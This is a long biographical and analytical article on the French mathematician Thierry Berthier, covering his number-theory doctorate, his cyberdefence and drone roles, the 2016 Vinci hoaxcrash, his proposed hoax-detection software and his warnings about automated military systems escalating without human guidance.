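# Thierry Berthier: from number theory to French cyberdefence and military AI

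## Training in number theory and the post at Limoges

Thierry Berthier is a French mathematician who trained in number theory and later became a researcher and media commentator on cyberdefence, military artificial intelligence and drones. He received a doctorate in mathematics at Besançon, in eastern France, in 1994, a year after a French journal published some of his calculations. By about 2017 he was teaching mathematics at the Université de Limoges and studying cyberattacks with a research programme at Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer academy. In 2018 he published a book on digital traces and false data with the philosopher Bruno Teboul. An undated Polytechnique Insights profile, *Thierry Berthier*, also lists roles at Hub France IA, a French association of organisations that work on AI, and Drones4Sec, a European federation for security drones.

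The title *maître de conférences*, which recurs in accounts of Berthier's career, refers to a permanent university post that combines teaching and research and ranks below full professor. The usual English translation is "lecturer", which can wrongly suggest a job limited to teaching. The research chairs (*chaires*) in his biography are research programmes, although "chair" in English normally means a professorship. A school or university hosts each one, and outside sponsors, often companies, usually pay for it. A researcher can belong to several while employed by a university elsewhere.

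### The doctorate at Besançon

Thierry Berthier completed a thesis under Georges Gras at the Université de Franche-Comté in 1994, according to his page in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of mathematics doctorates. Its title translates as "Generators and structure of the ideal class group of abelian number fields". Gras specialises in class field theory, the branch of number theory that deals with such groups, and later wrote a textbook on it.

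The thesis grew out of work under way by 1992 at the latest. *Sur la structure des groupes de classes relatives* (Gras, 1993) proves a theorem about class groups and has an appendix of numerical examples by "T. Berthier". The journal, the *Annales de l'Institut Fourier*, received the manuscript in June 1991 and a revision in April 1992. The running heads and closing address give both names, but the title page credits Gras with the article and Berthier with the appendix, so Berthier's contribution was the numerical examples rather than the theory.

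### What the 1993 appendix computed

Every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is added to the integers, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down any further. Mathematicians recover unique factorisation by working with ideals, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system. The simplest ideals consist of all the multiples of a single number. The elements of the ideal class group are classes of ideals, and the simplest ideals form its neutral element. The group measures how far unique factorisation fails. Factorisation is unique if the group has one element, but for √−5 it has two.

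A class group has a structure as well as a size. A group of nine elements can be cyclic, meaning that one element generates all the others, or it can be Z/3 × Z/3, which needs two generators. Theorems by Barry Mazur, Andrew Wiles and Victor Kolyvagin had already given the sizes of the pieces that Gras was studying in terms of generalised Bernoulli numbers, which a computer can calculate from a finite sum. But Gras (2016) points out in *Invariant Generalized Ideal Classes Structure Theorems for p-Class Groups in p-Extensions* that the size formula does not give the structure.

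The 1993 theorem gets at the structure with more Bernoulli numbers. It applies to a family of number fields F (the imaginary abelian fields) and to an odd prime p that does not divide the degree of F. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose t primes, each of which leaves remainder 1 on division by p and splits completely in F.
2. Use them to build a larger field, of degree p over F, and compute its Bernoulli number.
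3. Find the valuation of that number, which is a count of how many times a certain basic factor divides it. If the valuation is exactly t, then ideals of F lying above the chosen primes generate the piece of the class group under study.

The smallest t for which this works is the number of generators the piece needs. Gras also proved that suitable sets of primes make up a positive proportion of all the candidates, so they always exist. The proof does not show how soon a search will find one in practice, a question that Berthier's calculations address.

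The first example is the field Q(√−4027), whose class group is Z/3 × Z/3. Here p is 3, and Berthier chose the primes 13 and 19, so t is 2. The computed element is 654T + 308T², where T is ζ − 1 and ζ is a complex cube root of 1. The valuation counts factors of T, so T has valuation 1, and 3 has valuation 2 because it equals T² times a unit. Since 654 is 3 × 218, and 3 does not divide 218, the first term has valuation 2 + 1 = 3. The second term has valuation 2, because 3 does not divide 308. The sum has the smaller valuation, 2, which equals the number of primes. This proves that ideals above 13 and 19 generate the 3-part of the class group. The pairs {13, 43} and {19, 43} also pass the test. Mathematicians already knew the structure of this group, so the example checks the method and supplies explicit generators.

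Berthier also reported how often the test succeeds, based on 600 computations. For imaginary quadratic fields with a cyclic 3-class group, a single small prime proved cyclicity in about 3 cases out of 5. The rate was about 1 in 2 for primes that split in the field, which are the only ones that also yield a generator. This second rate is close to the 4 in 9 predicted by theory. In Gras's proof, a split prime must meet two independent conditions, and each holds for two primes in three when the group is cyclic and non-trivial.

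The rest of the appendix deals with cyclic fields of degree 4. In two of these, with p = 3, all five primes that Berthier tried passed. In a third, 13 and 31 passed and 19 failed. One success proves cyclicity, while repeated failures only suggest that the group needs more generators. After a very large number of trials, Berthier found one quartic field with a non-cyclic piece, Q(√(−541(37 + 6√37))) with p = 5. The appendix left the proof to a separate study, then in preparation, and Gras still described the field as a rare example in the later survey. Berthier later published 50 pages of numerical tables on quartic fields in the Besançon mathematics department's series, in the volume for 1992/93–1993/94.

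### Whether "T. Berthier" is the same person

The appendix gives only an initial, and Berthier is not a rare surname in France, so the identification needs some support. In a paper on generalised ideal classes, Gras (1994) cited forthcoming work on the same subject by "Th. Berthier", which narrows down the first name. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the full name, with the same university, the same supervisor and a thesis title that closely matches the theorem.

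This evidence links the appendix to a Thierry Berthier who took a doctorate at Besançon. The author note to Berthier and Teboul's 2018 book, *From Digital Traces to Algorithmic Projections*, links him to the cyberdefence researcher. According to the note, Berthier obtained a doctorate in mathematics at Besançon in 1994 and is a lecturer at Limoges. The note gives the institution's name as the "University of Sciences (Besançon)", which looks like a loose rendering of the science faculty where Gras and Berthier worked. It is safe to treat the two Berthiers as one person, because otherwise two people with that name would have had to complete mathematics doctorates in the same city in the same year.

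### The lectureship at Limoges

The University of Limoges confirms the post in *Cyber security*, an interview that introduces Berthier as a lecturer in mathematics and a researcher with the Saint-Cyr chair. The interview is undated, but Berthier mentions the false press release that drove down the share price of the construction company Vinci in November 2016, so it cannot be older than that. Together with the 2018 author note, it places Berthier at Limoges in the second half of the 2010s.

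Neither text gives the appointment's start date or department. It is also uncertain whether Berthier still holds the post. The Polytechnique Insights profile omits Limoges and describes him as a research associate in high-intensity combat and battlefield robotisation, alongside the roles at Hub France IA and Drones4Sec. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, because short profiles tend to list whatever is relevant to the article they accompany, and a *maître de conférences* can stay in post until retirement. The evidence supports describing him as "lecturer in mathematics at Limoges, as of 2018".

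Berthier taught mathematics, but the research attachment he named at Limoges was to a multidisciplinary chair on managing conflict and its aftermath, which the university's partnership foundation supports. In an interview with the University of Limoges, he said that businesses often finance chairs through sponsorship and that the format helps researchers find partners in other laboratories and in industry. He said that at Saint-Cyr, ideas from the laboratories could pass to start-ups, and that in the cyber field, large groups such as Thales and Airbus develop the products and buy the patents. This is a participant's favourable account of the system, but it shows that Berthier saw closeness to defence companies as a normal and useful part of the work, which is relevant to his later comments on the industry.

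### From number theory to cyberdefence

Berthier does not seem to have come to cyberdefence through cryptography, the obvious link between his two subjects. Widely used encryption methods depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and since the late 1980s cryptographers have also designed systems around the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, which appear in the first part of the appendix. But the research he described to the University of Limoges concerned malware, stealth software for extracting data, the psychology of attackers, and the spread and detection of false data, none of which requires class groups.

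Berthier may have carried over a way of working from mathematics. In the interview, Berthier spoke of designing new concepts in order to build instruments that measure cyber threats, and Berthier and Teboul devoted a chapter of their book to a formalism for the data that people leave behind when they use algorithms. Mathematical training is good preparation for writing definitions of that kind, but much less so for judging military doctrine or a hacking group's motives. On those subjects, Berthier's authority has to come from work done after the doctorate.

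It is hard to say when that work began. The Saint-Cyr chair dates from 2012, so Berthier cannot have joined it earlier, although he could well have been interested in security before then. The university's interview, the book's author note and the Polytechnique Insights profile give no posts or publications for the eighteen years between his thesis and 2012, and no reason for his change of subject. He may have spent most of that time teaching mathematics at Limoges, but without a starting date for the lectureship this is a guess.

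## Defence research posts and groups on AI, robots and drones

### The Saint-Cyr chair

The chair of cyberdefence and cybersecurity opened on 2 July 2012 at the Saint-Cyr academy in Coëtquidan, Brittany. Its sponsors were Sogeti, an IT services company in the Capgemini group, and Thales, which makes defence electronics and security systems. The first chairholder, Daniel Ventre, started the same day. According to Defense One's *France moves to boost cyber warfare skills among officer corps* (2012), Ventre wanted to teach cadets and serving officers, build a research programme with civilian and military partners in France and abroad, and make the academy a centre of expertise. The first courses were to cover the origins and targets of cyberattacks, the people who fight in cyberspace, national strategies, and ways to measure the threat.

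The chair approached these subjects through the humanities and social sciences, to complement technical research already under way elsewhere, according to its own description in the company database Motherbase (*Chaire Cyberdéfense et cybersécurité Saint-Cyr, Sogeti, Thales*). The academy's research centre, CREC (2022), later explained the reasons for a similar approach. Protecting the army's computer systems was mainly an engineering problem, but armed forces now also want to achieve military effects through networks and information, which the centre regards as mainly a matter for political and social science.

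In an interview with the University of Limoges some time after November 2016, Berthier said that the chair's researchers studied the technical, legal and geopolitical sides of an attack and the psychology of the attackers. His own work included hoaxcrashes, attacks that use false financial news to push down a share price. He was also interested in instruments for measuring cyber threats, which was one of Ventre's original teaching themes and probably the area where a mathematician had most to offer. Berthier was at the chair at the time of the interview but did not say when he had joined.

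The chair held its first conference at Les Invalides in Paris on 1 July 2013. Theatrum Belli's *Chaire de Cyberdéfense et cyberstratégie* (2013) describes it as well timed, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance were then in the news. In June 2019 the chair still had both companies in its name. École de l'air et de l'espace's *Programme Journée Chaires Cyber Interarmées* (2019) lists its holder, Jean-Paul Laborde, as a speaker on international cooperation at a meeting of the armed forces' cyber chairs.

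By February 2024 the chairholder was Nicolas Belloir, a computer scientist at the academy. On his personal web page, *Nicolas Belloir*, he calls it the "St-Cyr Thales" chair. Sogeti therefore seems to have left between 2019 and 2024, although the shorter name does not prove a change in funding. In October 2023 Belloir used the chair's money to recruit a doctoral student to work on data-centric security, which protects the data itself as well as the network around it.

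### The Limoges chair and the Institut Fredrik Bull

At his university, Berthier belonged to the chair on managing conflict and its aftermath (GCAC) and to IiRCO, an international institute for research on conflict. Pascal Plas directs both from the law and economics faculty, under the university's partnership foundation, according to their joint newsletter, *IiRC'INFO* (IiRCO, 2025).

IiRCO's *Le post-conflit* lists the institute's three lines of research: the legal management of conflict, its non-legal management, and the management of its memory. The institute also keeps an archive and publishes books and a journal, *Conflictualité*.

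Cyberdefence is not one of the three lines, but the use of cyberattacks in war probably connects it to them. Berthier did not mention any GCAC or IIRCO project in the interview. He said that the Syrian conflict had led to cyberattacks on all the warring parties since 2011, and that hacker groups often worked as mercenaries.

Atlantico, a French news site, lists Berthier as a member of the Institut Fredrik Bull in an undated author biography. The institute shares its name with the Norwegian engineer whose tabulating machines gave rise to the French computer company Bull. In the Limoges interview, Berthier said that he and his colleagues were discussing public fear of AI at the institute and the Saint-Cyr chair. He considered this fear irrational and was surprised to find it strongest among students. Neither source gives the institute's founders or funding, or the dates of his membership.

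### The AI security group at Hub France IA

Berthier's later roles deal more directly with AI and robots. Hub France IA is an independent association that has promoted the adoption of AI since 2017. Its brochure *Uniting the national AI ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 300 members, including large and small companies, technology suppliers, local authorities, laboratories and schools. The association also had more than ten working groups, which it says are meant to let members share experience, pool their tools and produce practical material.

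By June 2021 Berthier headed the association's "Artificial Intelligence Security" group, according to ActuIA (2021), a French news site about AI. Polytechnique Insights gives the name as "Security – Artificial Intelligence – Robotics". This is probably the same group with a wider remit, though neither source mentions a change of name.

It is unclear what the group produced under Berthier. The association now has a group called AI Security, but its leaders are General Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI work for the National Gendarmerie, and Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, the association's scientific adviser. According to Hub France IA's *AI Security*, Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, launched this group, and the consultancy HeadMind Partners leads it jointly with the association. It has two branches:

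- **Secure development.** This branch is reviewing the guide to securing generative AI that ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, published in April 2024. It looks for passages that would confuse security specialists who are new to AI.
- **Attacks and defences.** This branch has written a white paper, now in its third version. The fourth is to include fact sheets on individual attacks and a method for estimating what each would cost an organisation.

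Hub France IA's April newsletter, *Maitrisons notre IA* (2025), also announced a publication on the vulnerabilities of AI systems, which may be an earlier version of the same paper. The two groups' similar names are not enough to credit Berthier with any of this work. The current group may have replaced his, or both may exist.

### Drones4Sec

Drones4Sec launched in Paris on 22 June 2021 with seven founding members: the drone maker Parrot, the robot maker Shark Robotics, the French aerospace research agency ONERA, Orange Cyberdefense, Photonis, Obvious Technologies and WISeKey. Parrot took the presidency, represented by its head of security, Victor Vuillard, and Shark Robotics took the vice-presidency. Zenon7, a company specialising in European affairs, became the general secretariat. The companies Hoverseen and Icarus Swarms took charge of working groups on automatic flight and swarms.

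Drones4Sec (2021) named Berthier as scientific adviser in its launch statement, and ActuIA reported that he had accepted the role. He was not one of the founders. Polytechnique Insights calls him scientific director. He may have taken on a bigger role after the launch, or the two may be different translations of the same job title.

The federation calls itself an "action tank", while Unmanned Airspace's *European Drones4Sec UAS security trade association launched* describes it as a trade association of drone manufacturers and operators. It aims to promote European sovereignty in drones and robotics, run trials in Europe with EU support, and contribute to EU rules. It also wants to define what makes a drone trustworthy, including its cybersecurity and handling of personal data. When it launched, the federation promised a multilingual website where members could follow developments in the field,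 in addition to the working groups.

"Security" here means civil security. The federation's examples are searching for people after a natural disaster, helping at fires, inspecting infrastructure and guarding company sites. Some of the technology, such as swarm flight, is also useful to armies, but the Drones4Sec post alone is not evidence of work on weapons.

### The associate post on combat and robots

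Polytechnique Insights describes Berthier as a research associate in battlefield robotisation and high-intensity combat, meaning war between well-equipped armies, but does not name the host institution.

The most plausible candidate is CREC, the research centre at Saint-Cyr, because it works on this subject and Berthier already had a post at the academy. On 21 and 22 June 2022, CREC held a field exercise in which a robotised platoon used swarms of observation and combat drones. Gérard de Boisboissel, who directs the centre's observatory on new technologies for the armed forces, was preparing a report on the lessons. CREC also lists work by its researchers on autonomous weapons and cyber operations in high-intensity war.

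This guess may be wrong, because Boisboissel's division did not include Berthier among the four associate researchers it named in the centre's report for 2021 and 2022. He could have belonged to another division or joined later, so the host remains unconfirmed.

### Which posts are current

The three short biographies of Berthier overlap so little that they could almost describe two people: a university mathematician who studies cyberattacks and a specialist in drones and robots.

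| Post | University of Limoges | Atlantico | Polytechnique Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer at Limoges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saint-Cyr chair | Yes | Yes | No |
| GCAC and IIRCO | Yes | No | No |
| Institut Fredrik Bull | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hub France IA group | No | No | Yes |
| Drones4Sec | No | No | Yes |
| Associate post on combat and robots | No | No | Yes |

Much of the difference between the Limoges interview and the Polytechnique Insights profile probably comes from their dates, which may be several years apart. The profile must be later than June 2021, when Drones4Sec launched.

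Atlantico's biography of Berthier is harder to date. It appears above a list of 60 articles, one illustrated with a photograph from an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, so he was still contributing to the site that summer or later. But the biography includes Sogeti in the name of the Saint-Cyr chair, and Belloir had dropped it by February 2024. The biography is therefore probably older than the newest articles, and their dates do not show that Berthier still holds the posts it lists. It adds that he teaches in a computing department at Limoges.

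None of these sources confirms that Berthier held any of the posts in 2025 or 2026. The latest firm date is June 2021, for the Hub France IA group and Drones4Sec. Hub France IA and IIRCO were both active in 2025, but that does not show whether Berthier was still involved. A careful biography would describe him as head of an AI security group at Hub France IA and scientific adviser to Drones4Sec "as of June 2021", and would place his Saint-Cyr research in the second half of the 2010s without giving an end date.

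### Links with industry

Companies sponsor or help to run most of these organisations, and Berthier has presented this as an advantage. In the Limoges interview, he described sponsorship and the sale of patents, and called work with large groups such as Thales and Airbus essential. He also thought that chairs let researchers react quickly and suited both military and civil research.

The arrangement is common in French cyberdefence. Naval Group, Thales, the naval academy and the engineering school IMT Atlantique are founding members of the navy's chair. Another engineering school, ENSTA Bretagne (2019), announced that it was joining them to help supervise research and provide experimental facilities. The air force's chair brings together the air staff, Dassault and Thales, according to slides from the French information security conference RESSI (2019). Thales is thus a partner in the cyber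 chairs of all three services.

Sponsors' money can pay for doctoral students, as it did at Saint-Cyr in 2023, and the partnerships bring academics together with the people who build and operate the systems they study. The programme of the 2019 meeting listed a doctoral student from the navy's chair in a session on detecting attacks, alongside a naval captain and representatives of Thales and Naval Group. These contacts also gave someone with Berthier's background a way into a field where much of the useful information is confidential.

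The same links matter when reading Berthier's commentary, because organisations he has worked with stand to gain if he argues for stronger cyberdefence or for European drones. Thales sells cybersecurity and defence systems. Drones4Sec, a federation that includes drone manufacturers, wants to persuade decision-makers to choose "trusted" drones, which could help European manufacturers against foreign competitors. These links do not show that any sponsor influenced his views, and neither Drones4Sec nor ActuIA mentions payment for the advisory role.

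Readers need to know about these interests to allow for them, but outlets differ in what they disclose. Polytechnique Insights lists the Drones4Sec post directly under his name. Atlantico's biography mentions Thales and Sogeti, as part of the chair's title, but not Drones4Sec, so someone reading his views on drones there would not learn from it that he had advised a federation of drone companies.

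## Research on false data as a weapon

Berthier's 2018 book with Teboul sets out a theory of the false data he studied at the Saint-Cyr chair. He applied it to hoaxcrashes and to FOVI, the forged transfer orders that trick a company's staff into sending money to criminals. He also presented software to counter both, under the name Aletheion.

### From traces to projections

The book's French edition, *Des traces numériques aux projections algorithmiques*, starts with the digital trace, a set of strings of 0s and 1s that a system stores in a file after an interaction with a person. The file holds a program's output and any metadata created in the process. Berthier and Teboul object that a trace contains too little information about its origin. It may be impossible to tell from the file alone who produced it, on which system, with which program, or whether that person did so intentionally.

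An algorithmic projection includes those facts. In its smallest form, it is the data that a person leaves on a system S through an algorithm A at a given moment. All of a person's projections on S make up their S-projection, and their S-projections on every system make up their global projection, which reflects their digital identity. In simplified notation, with P(u, S, A, t) for the data that user u leaves on S through A at time t:

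- S-projection of u = the union of P(u, S, A, t) over all A and t
- global projection of u = the union of the S-projections of u over all S

Berthier and Teboul also separate voluntary projections from "systemic" ones, which a system records without the person deciding to supply them. Either kind can be open to the public or closed. Suppose a woman buys a kettle from an online shop and reviews it. Her review and delivery address are both voluntary, but only the review is open. The shop's server also records her IP address and the pages she viewed, which are systemic and closed. If the site automatically marks her review as a verified purchase, that label is systemic and open. All of these data belong to her S-projection on the shop.

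The split between voluntary and involuntary traces is not always clear. The book's introduction discusses search terms among the involuntary ones. People type these terms on purpose but do not choose to have them stored.

The fourth chapter defines the value of a piece of data relative to an algorithm and a moment. One of its examples is a false tweet that Berthier attributes to the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group. The tweet, posted from the Associated Press account on 23 April 2013, announced an attack on the White House. The Dow Jones index lost 147 points, or $136 billion in market value, within about two minutes, according to *Cyber-Communication malveillante à « très hautes fréquences »* (Laurier, Wolf and Pons, 2018), a study published by the École de guerre économique, a Paris business school. The index finished the day higher. For a program that trades on headlines, the tweet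 mattered a great deal at 13:08 and hardly at all once people knew it was false, although its text had not changed.

### Fake profiles and the Newscaster operation

A fictitious projection is data made up to look like the trace of a real person or event. An attacker can invent a person or impersonate a real one. *Des traces numériques aux projections algorithmiques* covers three ways to impersonate a real user: logging in with stolen details, imitating the user on the same system without logging in as them, and impersonating them from a different system.

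A fake journalist needs articles, colleagues and a career that are consistent with one another. The work grows quickly when several fake people claim to know each other. Ten of them form 45 pairs, and a contradiction in any pair could expose the whole group. The book treats maintaining this consistency as a separate problem.

Berthier and Teboul's main espionage case is Newscaster, also called Newsonair, an operation that used fake profiles. They emphasise that the profiles built trust by staying consistent over a long period. The same chapter covers the Vinci hoaxcrash, in which the attackers needed people to believe them for only a few minutes. The theory groups a slow deception with a very fast one, though the defences against them are likely to differ, since a target of Newscaster had time to check a new contact's background.

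### The Vinci hoaxcrash, minute by minute

On 7 November 2016 someone registered the domain vinci.group for €22.50. Vinci's real domain is vinci.com. The attackers put a copy of the company's website there, and on 22 November they used the domain to send news agencies a 590-word press release in French. In it they claimed that an internal audit had found irregular transfers of €2.49 billion in the 2015 accounts and €1.065 billion in the first half of 2016, that Vinci would therefore report losses for both periods, and that it had dismissed its finance director.

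The times below come from a ruling by France's financial markets regulator, the AMF (*Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019*), and from Vinci's chronology, which Laurier and colleagues reproduce.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The false release reaches Bloomberg and other agencies |
| 16:06–16:07 | Bloomberg publishes ten alerts based on it; Dow Jones also relays the news |
| 16:08 | A Bloomberg colleague who used to cover Vinci warns the two journalists about an earlier hoax, from 2014, and notices the wrong domain |
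| 16:10 | Vinci's spokesman denies the story by telephone |
| 16:14–16:16 | Bloomberg deletes the alerts and publishes corrections |
| 16:15 | Trading stops, with the share down more than 18% |
| 16:19 | Trading resumes and the price climbs |
| 16:27 | A second false release, also in Vinci's name, denies the dismissal |
| 17:02 | Vinci distributes a written denial |
| 17:35 | A third false message claims responsibility |

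The share closed 3.78% down. In the interview with the University of Limoges, Berthier said it had lost more than 18% of its value in four minutes. The AMF's figure of 18.28% confirms the size of the fall. The École de guerre économique study gives a drop from €61.81 to €49.93, or 19.2%, probably because it starts from a slightly higher price.

Berthier's figure of four minutes is harder to confirm. The AMF places the fall within the eight minutes after Bloomberg's first alert, which is the safer figure to use, and Laurier and colleagues write that 7 billion euros were lost in 7 minutes. Berthier did not explain his figure, but he may have left out the pauses in trading or timed only the steepest part of the fall.

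The €7 billion figure is the drop in Vinci's total market value, most of which was soon reversed. But the AMF put the loss to investors who sold on the false news at €6.5 million, about a thousandth of that amount.

Nobody has identified the attackers. The financial prosecutor closed the criminal case without finding them, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021). Laurier and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis among others, that the attackers could have bought shares at the bottom and sold them on the way up. Berthier later listed the motive as financial speculation, which is plausible but unproven.

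### Aletheion and the case for an automatic response

Berthier made his argument for automation in the undated slides *ALETHEION*, which carry the reference of a call for proposals under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme. They cover the AMF's recommendations after the Vinci affair, so they date from 2017 or later. A hoaxcrash takes 5 to 7 minutes, he argued, and markets react so fast that the response can only be algorithmic. He proposed three products:

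- **HoaxDetect**, for news agencies, would analyse the text and metadata of an incoming release. It would compare them with a database of hoax scenarios, contexts and actors, calculate a truthfulness score, and raise an alert if the score was low.
- **HoaxBlock**, for listed companies, would distribute genuine press releases through a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards.
- **FOVIDetect**, for company accounts departments, would run on top of the staff's email. It would score each message for its resemblance to a fraudulent transfer request and automatically ask for confirmation in doubtful cases.

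In a typical FOVI message, the fraudster poses either as the head of the company ordering an urgent payment or as a supplier with new bank details. Berthier counted 2,300 complaints from French companies since 2013 and more than €500 million in losses, an average of about €217,000 per complaint. The speed argument is much weaker here, because an accountant can telephone the supposed sender before paying. Laurier and colleagues thought fraud by fake company heads had passed its peak because finance departments had learned to recognise it. They thought attacks on shareholders would probably replace it.

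The slides name Berthier as Aletheion's contact and describe its plans in the first person plural, but do not give him a title. He was clearly its spokesman and probably one of the people behind it, but it is unknown whether he founded, owned or managed it. The data model for the English version of HoaxDetect had been translated, and the processing model was still in development. Berthier hoped to connect FOVIDetect to a security monitoring platform with a partner such as IBM or Thales, and to extend detection to images and video.

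The slides mention no customers, and the later Polytechnique Insights profile does not list Aletheion among Berthier's roles. He may have dropped the project, sold it or left it to others. There is no evidence that any of the three products went into regular use.

He had a commercial interest in the argument, since a company selling automatic detectors benefits if customers believe that nothing else is fast enough. The claim is therefore worth testing against other evidence, starting with the figure of 5 to 7 minutes. Berthier's slides list six hoaxcrashes with their motives, and Laurier and colleagues give durations for the same six.

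| Target | Year | Motive, according to Berthier | Duration, according to Laurier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press account | 2013 | Political, linked to the Syrian conflict | 2 minutes |
| Whitehaven Coal | 2013 | Political, environmental activism | 23 minutes |
| G4S | 2014 | Political activism | About 30 minutes |
| Avon | 2015 | Economic | 25 minutes |
| Fitbit | 2016 | Economic and activist | About 30 minutes |
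| Vinci | 2016 | Economic | 7 minutes |

Only the Vinci case falls within the range. Four of the others lasted more than 20 minutes, long enough for a person to make several telephone calls. The Associated Press case lasted two minutes, which supports Berthier's point about speed but leaves little time for someone to read and act on even an automatic warning.

### Whether checks or trading halts would have worked

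Berthier's argument concerns the response once an attack has begun, but an agency can prevent the crash altogether by checking a release before publishing it. The Vinci case shows that this can be quick. Bloomberg's journalists sent the first alert 64 seconds after receiving the release, without reading all of it. A colleague spotted the wrong domain about three minutes after the release arrived, and the spokesman's denial came about two minutes later. If the journalists had waited for those checks, Bloomberg would not have published the story.

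The Cour d'appel de Paris found that the wording of the release should have made them suspicious. It contained English-sounding phrases such as "la compagnie" for the company, described the management as very shocked, and denied rumours of insolvency about a company in good financial health. A look at Vinci's real website would have shown that the release wasn't there.

However, some obvious checks would have failed. When the journalists rang the number on the release, someone confirmed that the release was genuine. The link led to the copied website, which displayed the same text. The checks that worked used information from outside the message: a colleague's memory, the official domain, and a direct call to the real head of communications, whom Bloomberg's bureau chief knew.

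Competition makes such checks harder to enforce. Bloomberg argued in court that markets need financial news quickly, and Dow Jones and the German agency DPA also relayed the false release. An agency that waits while its rivals publish is late with the news and may not prevent the crash. This is the strongest argument for a tool like HoaxDetect, which might reduce the delay to seconds.

But Bloomberg already had a similar tool. Its NQUE software marked emails from unknown senders in red. When the hoax arrived, it recognised addresses from only 8 of the 40 companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index, and Vinci was not one of them. A genuine Vinci release would therefore have triggered the same warning, which journalists could dismiss with one click. One of the two journalists did not use the software at all, and the other used it only for other functions.

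Any detector could have the same trouble if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 genuine releases for every hoax, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. It would produce 100 false alarms for each real attack, and journalists may learn to ignore it. Berthier's slides give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for HoaxDetect or FOVIDetect, so we cannot tell whether they would have done better than NQUE.

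Simpler technical measures could also have helped. Laurier and colleagues point out that digitally signed email had existed for about twenty years, though companies rarely used it. An alert on newly registered domains resembling Vinci's could have given the company 15 days' warning. After the attack, the AMF (2017) advised agencies to check the sender's domain and compare releases with those sent through approved distributors. It advised companies to watch for lookalike domains, publish outside trading hours where possible, and keep an emergency procedure ready.

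Trading halts are automatic, so in that sense Berthier was right about the need for algorithms. But price moves trigger them, so they work without any check on whether the news is true. Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, already paused trading in CAC 40 shares after a move of 10%, and it halted Vinci three times that afternoon, twice as the price fell and once as it rose. If the limit is measured from the new price after each pause, two falls of 10% make a total fall of 19%, close to the actual drop.

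The AMF asked Euronext to tighten the limit and set a minimum pause long enough for traders to examine the situation. A ten-minute pause at the first halt would have lasted past 16:14, when Bloomberg began its corrections, and would probably have kept the fall to around 10%. But tighter limits also delay trading when bad news is true.

The courts also gave agencies a financial reason to check releases before publishing. The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019. The Cour d'appel cut this to €3 million because of the quick corrections, but held that the journalists should have known the release was false. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 85 FS-B+R* (2024) upheld the reduced fine. Overall, the evidence supports using automation to help with checking, but not Berthier's stronger claim that only an algorithm can respond in time.

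### What the formalism adds

In the book's terms, the attackers built a fictitious projection of Vinci from a different system. The email, the copied website and the telephone contact supported one another, as a group of fake profiles would. The message was most valuable to trading programs just after 16:06 and lost most of its value once the denials spread. An investigator using the formalism would also ask who produced a piece of data, on which system, with which algorithm and when. In the Vinci case, checking which system sent the email would have exposed the fraud, because it came from vinci.group.

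A careful journalist would ask the same thing without any notation. The AMF, the Cour d'appel, and Laurier and colleagues all explained the attack in ordinary language, and the formalism adds no cause that they missed. Its basic definitions also provide no probability that a release is false and no estimate of how far a share will fall. HoaxDetect would have needed such a probability, or at least a reliable score, but Berthier describes it as using semantic analysis and a database of past scenarios, and gives no formula derived from projections.

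The formalism is more useful for classification. It gives researchers a common way to describe stolen accounts, invented people and forged press releases, and a consistent way to record where each piece of data came from. That could help them build the kind of database HoaxDetect required.

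## Publications and public arguments about AI

Berthier has written about AI for military readers, producing definitions, classifications and formulas that others can check. He also discusses AI, much more loosely, in interviews and news commentary for the general public.

### Where the work appears

The closest Berthier has to a regular column is his work for Atlantico, which calls itself a liberal-conservative outlet with a network of experts. His author page there lists 60 pieces. Three recent ones, each with a second contributor, cover the Chinese model Kimi K3, the use of AI to contest fines, and AI's energy needs. These three are news commentary, not reviewed research. Polytechnique Insights has a contributor profile for Berthier, but the profile lists no articles.

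His more technical work is in defence publications. In May 2019 the *Revue Défense Nationale*, a French defence journal, published his article on what autonomy could add to semi-autonomous weapons. It was probably peer-reviewed, because the University of Namur's research database lists another article in the same issue, *Ethique et autonomie* (2019), as peer-reviewed. For a defence conference in Rennes that year, Berthier and five co-authors, including Gérard de Boisboissel of CREC, wrote a paper on how far autonomous systems multiply the strength of a ground combat group.

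Berthier's fullest argument about robots in war appears in his 2021 conference slides, *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, and in a longer 2022 essay, *Le combat haute intensité*. The French army published the essay with a note that it was not an official position. He signed both as a research associate at CREC, the Saint-Cyr research centre.

### Automatic defences that set one another off

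In his interview with the University of Limoges, some time after the Vinci hoax of November 2016, Berthier warned that defence AI could one day cause a crisis or a conflict. He said that certain automatic mechanisms, if triggered in sequence, could "get into resonance" and become unstable without human guidance. He said "we showed" this in a recent article, but gave no title or co-authors, and the article remains unidentified. It is probably not one of the 2019 papers, whose titles concern the military usefulness of armed robots.

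Berthier gave only this outline. An invented example shows how such a sequence might run:

1. Country A's software detects an intrusion in a radar network and jams the suspected source without asking anyone.
2. Country B's software classifies the jamming as preparation for an air raid and puts missile batteries on alert.
3. A's sensors register the alert, and a second program launches armed drones.
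4. B's software classifies the drones as an attack and fires.

Every system has followed its rules, and nobody has decided to start a war. The original intrusion could have been the work of a criminal or a false alarm.

For this to happen, each system's action has to trigger the next system, all of them need authority to act without approval, and the exchange has to run faster than officers can understand it. Above all, the reactions must not die away. After 20 rounds, reactions that grow by 20% each time reach about 38 times the original strength, while reactions that shrink by 20% each time fall to about 1% of it. Strictly speaking, this is runaway feedback rather than resonance, which in physics means that a repeated push matches a system's natural rhythm.

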